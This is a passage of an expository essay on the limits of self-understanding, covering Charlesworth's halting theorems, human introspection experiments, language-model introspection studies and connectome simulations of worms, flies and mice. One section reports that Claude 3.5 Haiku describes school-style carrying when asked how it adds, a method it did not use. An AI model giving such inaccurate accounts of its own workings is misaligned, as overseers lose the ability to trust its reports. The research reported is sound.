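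His argument also covers groups that no program can simulate. Nobody could express such a group as an algorithm, so by Knuth's criterion nobody could fully understand it. If a program can simulate the group, there is a true statement about a variant of that program that the group cannot master. Charlesworth argues that the group cannot fully comprehend itself in either case. He applies the same reasoning to an individual and concludes that human cognition could never fully comprehend its own inputs and outputs.

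Each contrary program defeats only one particular group, so the result for groups is narrower than it may sound. One member can still correctly answer a question that the group gets wrong. Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether their contrary program stops. Two say it does, and the third, Rosa, says it never stops. The group's answer is "it stops", so the program runs forever and Rosa is right.

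If two more people join and agree with Rosa, the larger group also answers correctly, because the contrary program still simulates the original three. The group of five has its own blind spot, about a different program. Charlesworth similarly treats people using a computer as a different agent from the people alone, so a conclusion about the combination doesn't automatically hold for the people by themselves.

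The rule against outside help leaves out much of how science works. *Paradigms for computation*, a post on an internet forum, criticizes classical work on the limits of computation for picturing a fixed program running "in a dark room". People and modern AI systems keep learning from the world. The post also criticizes logicians for not studying algorithms that sometimes fail, which is unfair to Charlesworth. But his agents do have to work alone on each question, whereas scientists run experiments and read what others have found. A defender could count everything the scientists consult as part of the agent. That larger agent would also have a blind spot, but it might include most of the world's laboratories and libraries.

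### The Comprehensibility Theorem

Charlesworth proved his other theorem in 2006 and explained it at length in 2014. Roughly, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about a program's answers to halting questions, it can also deduce that the program lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems.

The agent must be able to prove, for every halting question, whether the program answers it wrongly. It must be able to prove what the program would answer whenever such a proof exists. It must also be able to prove that anything the program outputs is an attempt to answer the question, and to draw a few simple conclusions from these facts.

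For example, suppose a program W runs any program it receives and answers "it stops" if that program stops. W never gives any other answer, so it is never wrong. W's contrary program runs W to find out whether the contrary program itself stops. W then runs the contrary program, which runs W again, and so on without end. W never answers, so the contrary program never stops. Anyone who follows this argument knows the correct answer to a halting question that W will never answer.

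Charlesworth describes the general case as a game called CHESS ("CHEcking the Stopping of Software") between the agent and the program. Each player has to decide whether a given program stops. The agent wins if it is right and its opponent is wrong. It also wins if it is right and proves both that its answer is right and that its opponent will not give the correct answer.

The agent can always win with the opponent's contrary program. If the opponent answers, its answer is wrong, so an agent that can prove what the answer was knows that the opposite is correct. If the opponent does not answer, the agent can prove that the opponent gives no wrong answer. Any answer would be wrong, so the agent can conclude that the opponent gives none and that the contrary program runs forever.

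Now suppose that the opponent is a perfect simulation of the agent. It cannot lack a capability that the agent has, so the agent cannot deduce the required facts about it. To derive a limit on self-understanding from this, Charlesworth needs a premise he calls Knuth's Thesis, which is that fully understanding something in the physical world requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He takes no position on whether the premise is true.

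The theorem also demands more of an agent than understanding a program normally involves. Anyone can understand a program that prints "it stops" in response to every question about whether a given program stops. But someone who could prove, in every case, whether that answer was wrong could tell which programs never stop, and Turing's work implies that no program can do this. So no computer could understand even this simple program by the theorem's full standard.

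Charlesworth writes that the requirement could be greatly reduced, and his proof uses only the question about the contrary program. If the requirement were reduced to that question, the theorem would show only that an agent studying its own simulation cannot deduce the required facts about how the simulation handles the question.

### Does a blind spot prevent full understanding?

Few people seem to have replied to Charlesworth in print. Logicians who write about Gödel and the mind have mostly discussed idealised mathematicians and the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Few others have therefore tested Charlesworth's inference that an agent with a blind spot cannot fully comprehend itself.

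The COAT theorem holds even for a rock, one of Charlesworth's own examples, so a blind spot is not a sign of a complex mind. A rock never answers, so its contrary program runs forever, and the rock cannot output that fact. Charlesworth accepts that self-comprehension is an interesting question only for agents with a high level of cognition. But the theorem does not depend on the agent's complexity, so it does not support Hayek's argument that a brain is too complex to explain itself.

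An agent can also have a blind spot and still fully understand how it answers questions. Suppose Anna decides to answer "it stops" to every halting question. She has a correct description of how she answers these questions, she can predict each answer, and she knows why she will give it. She can even work out that her contrary program runs forever, but when asked about it, she follows her policy and wrongly answers "it stops". By the definition used here, she fully understands how she answers halting questions, although she may know nothing about her neurons.

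Charlesworth could reply that Anna has not mastered the truth about her contrary program, because he uses "mastery" in a strict sense. An agent has mastered the answer to a halting question only if its first choice is the true statement when someone offers it both "it stops" and "it runs forever". He accepts that an agent might fail this test and still call the true statement true when asked about it on its own. For example, someone might blurt out "it stops" and realise a minute later that the program must therefore run forever. She would then know the truth without having mastered it in Charlesworth's sense.

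Real people may have a blind spot for the more ordinary reason that the question is too long to read. The text of a person's contrary program would include a complete simulation of her answers. If the simulation needed a number for every synapse in her cortex, she would die long before she finished reading it, and the program would run forever.

The other half of Charlesworth's argument, about agents that no program can simulate, depends entirely on Knuth's criterion. If genuine randomness made a person impossible to simulate, a scientist studying her from outside would face the same obstacle as she would in studying herself, so the limit would come from the randomness rather than from self-study.

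Charlesworth asks whether later theorems might reveal wider limits, as happened after Gödel published his incompleteness theorem in 1931. Gödel's theorem at first seemed to affect only statements about a formal system itself. Mathematicians later found more ordinary examples, such as Goodstein's theorem about sequences of whole numbers, which nobody can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic alone. Someone might similarly discover that agents have blind spots about matters other than their own contrary programs. Even so, others might still be able to learn what one agent cannot, just as mathematicians proved Goodstein's theorem by using stronger axioms.

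## How accurately people and language models describe their own workings

The theorems don't rule out a mind knowing a great deal about itself. Experiments so far suggest that people and language models sometimes report their inner states correctly, but there is much less evidence that either can observe the process that produces its answers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude could sometimes tell when a researcher had planted an idea in its internal activity. Studies from 2026 have reproduced the effect in other models, but researchers disagree about whether it is introspection.

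Several of these experiments compare a system's report about itself with the guess of an outsider who has the same information about the situation. If the guess is just as accurate, the report is not evidence that the system has inside knowledge of its own workings.

### The causes people give for their own behaviour

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe why they do things. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

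In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make them think of the brand Tide. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the words they had memorised. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Many of them may have been right, because if 20 students in 100 say "Tide" and 10 would have said it anyway, the cue changed the answers of only about half of those 20, and nobody can tell which students they were.

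Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody, but all of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

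According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behavior with a common-sense theory about what usually causes what. The theory sometimes fits the case, so the report can be true even though the person did not observe their own mental process. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part, and these people's guesses closely matched what participants had said about themselves, including the mistakes.

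*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. It also calls the comparison between participants and outsiders confounded. Agreement between the two groups would prove little by itself, since a participant might observe the true cause and an outsider might guess it, but that would not explain why both made the same mistakes.

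Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and accepted that people might do better with coaching or if interrupted in the middle of a decision. The studies therefore show that people's explanations after the fact are often wrong, but not that people can never observe their own thinking.

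### People who defend a choice they did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper was wrong about her own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect such errors in individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

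Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including trials in which they mentioned it only later, they noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Raters who did not know which choices were swapped judged the reasons for the wrong face to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for the right one. Some reasons could only have been about the wrong face. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde might praise the other woman's dark hair. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

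Later studies found similar rates of immediate detection but much higher rates when researchers asked again. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore immediately noticed 16.9 per cent of 160 swaps. By the time the researchers had asked about any problems, 75 per cent of the participants had mentioned a swap. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10 per cent of swaps immediately, but more than half afterwards.

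In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that people notice far more than they say. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. After being told about the trick, they identified 115 of 135 swaps that they had let pass, and wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the unswapped trials. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Ten people never objected, but all ten later said they had noticed. Nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture.

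The result was weaker for faces, which the original experiment had used. In a second study, 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 face swaps they had not reported at the time. Johansson had also told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled out fear of speaking up. People probably do miss some swaps, but the 13 per cent figure greatly understates how many they notice.

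These experiments test whether people know what they chose, which is the result of a mental process. Someone who spotted every swap could still be wrong about why she preferred the face she chose. The participants who noticed a swap and went along with it could give reasons for a choice they knew they hadn't made, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the speaker has observed anything.

### Overrating one's grasp of everyday devices

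People also overestimate how well they understand things other than their own minds. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities.

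Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

The cause is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while holding a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. The same confusion could easily affect people's beliefs about their own minds, since everyone is practised at using memory and attention. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up, and predicts that search engines and AI will make the illusion worse.

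Trying to write down an explanation exposes gaps in a person's understanding, as Knuth said programming a computer does. An explanation of the mind is harder to check than an explanation of a zip, because there is no expert account of the mind to compare it with.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the outsider test to language models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same information about the first. The first model predicted itself better, so it seemed to be using something the second model lacked.

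A correct prediction of one's own behavior need not come from knowledge of how one works. A diner can predict what she will order by imagining the menu and seeing what appeals to her, and she may be right every time without knowing why she likes fish. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point about language models, as Binder and colleagues had done themselves: a model may predict its answer by running the same calculation that would produce the answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports the failure in its title from its own tests, and raises a further difficulty. Two models with different training may differ in how well they predict anything, so a gap between them might have nothing to do with introspection.

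A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarise, tested more directly whether models can report what causes their decisions. The researchers trained models to weigh different features by randomly chosen amounts when classifying things, and the models then reported those amounts accurately. The stocking shoppers got this kind of fact wrong. But the models may have stored the amounts during training and recalled them later, without observing their decisions as they made them.

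### Planting a concept in a model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) fully describes the Anthropic experiments, which change these numbers directly. To find how the model represents bread, Lindsey recorded its activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If there were only three activations, and they were 5, 2 and 7 for bread and 4, 2 and 3 on average for other words, the difference would be 1, 0 and 4. Lindsey then told the model that he might inject a thought, added a multiple of this difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

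With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a planted concept and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing planted. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own words. Planting a concept didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

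The model failed much more often than it succeeded. When Lindsey planted "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. When he asked only whether anything felt unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. He warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as what the planted thought feels like.

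In another experiment, which resembles the trick with the faces, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. But if he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model must have been drawing on those activations, because the text was the same. It therefore had some real information about its past states, but Lindsey could also alter those states to make it claim an intention it never had.

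### Is the model doing more than detecting something odd?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test in models whose weights are public. They found that the ability appears only in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts, so they then suppressed the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests. The table gives their results for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

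| Version of the model | Detected a planted concept | Claimed to detect one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version said yes about as often when nothing was planted as when a concept was, so its answers did not show whether a concept was present. The third detected far more, although it named the right concept in only 24.1 per cent of trials. In a separate test, a small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts outside its training data, without more false alarms. Current models may therefore be able to report on their own workings better than they normally do.

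Macar and colleagues also traced detection to parts of the network that respond to almost any disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different parts, in later layers. This would explain why a model can report that something is there without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found, from nearly 88,000 trials, that two open models could detect a disturbance but not identify the concept.

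Smaller models may only appear to detect planted concepts. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) planted concepts in models, then asked either about injected thoughts or about a plain fact for which the right answer was no. In all 40 settings, a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect. They note that larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem, and Lindsey's tests with unrelated questions suggest that Opus 4.1 does not. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses a related difficulty by switching off the planted concept before the model answers, so that the concept cannot directly push the model towards particular words. According to the paper's title, models can still detect the concept.

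Singh and colleagues examined what models that pass Lindsey's test are detecting. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had passed the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell altered prompts from injected thoughts. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

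This is a strong objection to the claim that these models observe their own activations. It is less decisive for Claude, because outsiders had no access to the version Lindsey tested. He found that Claude models could name a planted concept while copying the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply confuse the two. But he did not use prompts like those of Singh and colleagues, and he accepts that he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states.

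Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of experiment, in which earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but a simple classifier that could see only the input did at least as well, just as outsiders had matched Nisbett and Wilson's participants. The model's success therefore need not reflect knowledge of its own activity. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

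### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

A model can also describe a method it did not use. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

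When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey mentions misdescribed calculations like this one as an example of inaccurate self-report.

The model learned to add because doing so helped it predict text, and it learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. Someone who had never seen the model could have given the same account of how it adds, so by the outsider test, its account shows no inside knowledge either. The model also lacked the written record that lets a child doing the sum on paper describe each step accurately.

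Detecting a planted concept would not have helped the model describe this method. A correct report of "bread" gives one fact about the activations at one moment. To describe the addition correctly, the model would have to identify what each part of the network does and how the results combine. Full understanding, as defined here, requires that kind of description for everything the system does.

### Checking a report against the inside

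To check whether a self-report is accurate, researchers need another way of knowing the truth. With people, they can usually arrange to know one or two facts, such as which face a participant chose or where the stockings lay. Measurements of the body add a little. Grassi and colleagues used pupil size to tell swapped pictures from unswapped ones and were right in 65.5 per cent of trials. Always guessing the more common kind would have been right in about 51 per cent. They could not tell from pupil size which swaps people would report.

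Researchers can record every activation in a language model, run it again on the same text, change one number and see whether the model's report about itself changes. No laboratory can record or repeat a person's brain activity so completely. Because models allow these tests, Singh and colleagues expect future studies to support claims about introspection with evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

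A complete record of a model's activations doesn't by itself show whether the model's report is true, any more than a list of transistor voltages shows how a calculator adds. The researchers could tell that the model had misdescribed how it added 36 and 59 only because they had worked out the method it used. Nobody has yet worked out how large models do most of what they do.

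## How far complete data has brought understanding of nervous systems

Neuroscientists often blame slow progress on a shortage of data. They can usually record only a small part of a brain, and only for a short time. If missing data is the main obstacle, complete data about a simpler system should be enough to show how that system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this idea on a computer chip that engineers already understand.

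### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers such as the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulator based on this wiring diagram. The simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. They recorded the simulated chip as it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

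Engineers can explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of small stores called registers or exchanges data with other parts of the computer. An arithmetic unit does the sums using adders, which are made of logic gates, each consisting of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would recover any of this explanation.

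The analysis began with the chip's wiring. An algorithm for finding types of neuron had sorted the transistors in one region into several types, such as those that store data and those that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors connect. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show what the chip computes.

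Next they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists disable a brain area and infer what it does from what the animal can no longer do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the rest stopped only one game. These last transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that only one of the games happened to depend on, so it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

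Neuroscientists also describe neurons by what they respond to most. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. The link probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Other methods gave results that resembled findings about brains. Most pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they saw rhythms similar to brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and were little help in explaining how information moved through the chip.

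Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

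Jonas and Kording started with a complete description and a perfect simulation of the chip, so they could already predict anything it would do. Their methods added very little explanation.

Jonas and Kording admit that their results may apply less to brains than they seem to. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel on a huge scale, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. A better objection is that their experiments were too crude. They watched the chip do only three complicated things, and they accept that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single sum. Another objection is that neuroscientists usually start with a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording agree that a correct guess about a brain's structure would be fairly easy to test,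 but point out that the number of possible guesses is vast.

The chip has a compact explanation, but these methods did not reveal it even with complete data. If they also fail to reveal one for a brain, that is weak evidence that the brain doesn't have one.

### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them, called a connectome, since the 1980s. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the early map left a major gap among the neurons of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and that people had filled the gap by assuming, without good reason, that some neurons were typical of others.

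*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts what its neurons do. Every 30 seconds, the researchers used light to activate one neuron in a worm's head and watched which others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, either directly or through other neurons.

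Randi and colleagues then built a simulation from the connectome and compared its predictions with these measurements. Pairs of neurons for which it predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but the overall match was poor. The simulation's R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average response, was below 0. Adjusting the strength of each connection to fit the measurements improved the score, but the match was still poor.

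One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, and expect there are more.

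The simulation also relied on guesses about how neurons behave, so some of its errors may come from those guesses rather than from the wiring. But some pairs of neurons with a direct connection showed no measurable response, and that mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation. The worms were also not quite normal, since Randi and colleagues had to hold them still, and the modified worms crawled at less than a fifth of the usual speed even when free to move.

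Scientists have a good description of the worm's wiring and a partial description of its signals. The measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. In some cases, such as the neuron RID, scientists can also explain why one neuron affects another. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a more recent model, which covers only a core set of neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards. With no input, the model's neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement. Nobody has a simulation that reliably predicts what all 302 neurons will do.

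### Simulating a fruit fly's brain from its wiring

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's whole brain. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), a Russian article on what such maps can do. Researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographed each one with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and hundreds of scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Lichtman would settle for this kind of description. It shows which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strong a signal each contact passes on or how learning changes it.

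Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps with very simple assumptions. Every neuron in their simulation follows the same rule. Let v be the neuron's voltage above its resting level and g the signal it is receiving, both in millivolts. With time in milliseconds,

dv/dt = (g − v)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

So v moves towards g while g fades. When an upstream neuron fires, it adds 0.275 to g for each excitatory synapse between the two neurons, or subtracts 0.275 for each inhibitory one. If v reaches 7, the neuron fires and v returns to 0. Because g fades while v is still rising, one firing has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275. The other numbers came from earlier work or from the map.

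In every run, switching on the simulated neurons that sense sugar also activated MN9, a neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, this happened in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Shiu and colleagues also used the simulation to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthparts if activated, then tested the predictions in living flies. The simulation picked out 11 types, and 10 of them had the effect. So did four of the 95 types it ruled out. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right. Across all 164 predictions they tested, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without the 106 cell types.

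The simulation also helped explain some results. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and an experiment confirmed this. Shiu and colleagues traced the difference to three neurons that seem to block the second group's signal. Silencing those three in the simulation allowed the second group to activate the grooming neuron too. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly, but the explanation is the kind Hayek asked for, because it covers what would happen under different conditions.

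The simulation failed where its assumptions were wrong. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that works by quieting others has no activity to reduce. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on chemical signals similar to those in the worm.

### Adding what the circuit is for

A second model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built it from the wiring of 64 cell types, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown parameters. They estimated these by training the model to detect movement in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

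Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with experiments from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or more to dark, the typical prediction of which they preferred was correct. The model also identified the two well-known families of neurons that respond to movement in particular directions.

Lappalainen and colleagues then replaced the trained numbers with random ones. The model still predicted the preferences for light or dark accurately, but it had to be trained on the circuit's task to predict well which neurons respond to which direction. In Marr's terms, knowledge from the computational level helped to fill in the levels below. Jonas and Kording's methods used no such knowledge about the chip.

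The wiring and the task together did not fully determine the unknown numbers. The 50 versions ended up with different values but performed the task about equally well, so a version that predicts the right responses may still produce them differently than a real fly does.

Researchers can sometimes work out what neurons do by studying how they are wired together. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed that six cell types in the fly's visual system help the fly see shapes, a prediction for others to test.

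### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. An upload, or brain emulation, would be a simulation that reproduces what a particular brain does.

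A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described more modest work, in which the company had combined models that other scientists had already published. The table shows where each part came from.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | Measured, in the FlyWire map |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Inferred by software |
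| How each neuron responds to its inputs | The single rule used by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body | A published model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Mostly chosen by hand |

More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain towards its body, but Eon used only a handful of them to control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. The simulated brain could therefore make the fly turn left, but a separate program calculated its leg movements. Andregg told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body. The simulation also largely lacked hunger, learning and hormones. Eon wrote that its results did not prove that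 wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to link the two. The fly walked, although a worm has no legs. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain is realistic.

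The paper's reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The researchers had not checked whether a randomly connected network would do just as well, and a worm's neurons produce crawling rhythms that might really help with walking. One reviewer asked how anyone could have spotted the problem if the brain had come from a fly. One answer is to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, which almost always made feeding fail. The sphinx also does not exactly copy Eon's method, because its makers trained its links, while Eon chose its own by hand.

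In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body and which Eon had to work without. Within days, people online posted demonstrations of simulated flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The maker of the fly that played Beat Saber said it had learned one track and could not play others.

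Scientists have measured the fly's wiring. They can simulate its whole brain crudely, predict some responses in a few circuits well, and explain a few of them.

### Predicting what a mouse's neurons will do

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings of its neurons that researchers made before cutting up the tissue.

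In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network directly on recordings of neurons, without the wiring that the fly researchers used. Eight mice watched videos for more than 900 minutes in total while the researchers recorded about 66,000 neurons. Part of the network, the core, learned what the mice had in common. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core unchanged and trained only the parts that deal with that mouse's eye position, movement and individual neurons.

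They scored the network by dividing the correlation between its predictions and the real responses by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. If noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.5, a model that reaches 0.35 scores 0.7. With less than 30 minutes of video from each new mouse, the network typically scored above 0.65 on new videos. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. For the mouse in the MICrONS project, the scores for different recordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.76.

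The network also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and striped patterns, although it had trained only on natural videos. On drifting stripes it scored above 0.55 after training on a new mouse's responses to 16 minutes of video. This partly answers the worry that a predictive model fails when conditions change, but all the tests used images on a screen. A score of 0.65 means the network accounts for only about 42 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could predict (0.65² ≈ 0.42).

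Wang and colleagues' network makes predictions without explaining them, and people would have to study the network itself to find out how it works. But researchers can use such a model to look for explanations, because they can run as many experiments on it as they like, even after the mouse has died. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) combined a model of this kind with the MICrONS wiring to study how far an image can change while a neuron keeps responding to it. Neurons that receive signals tolerated more change than the neurons that send them. The study presents this as part of a new general principle of how the mouse primary visual cortex is organised.

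### Can a brain's working be compressed?

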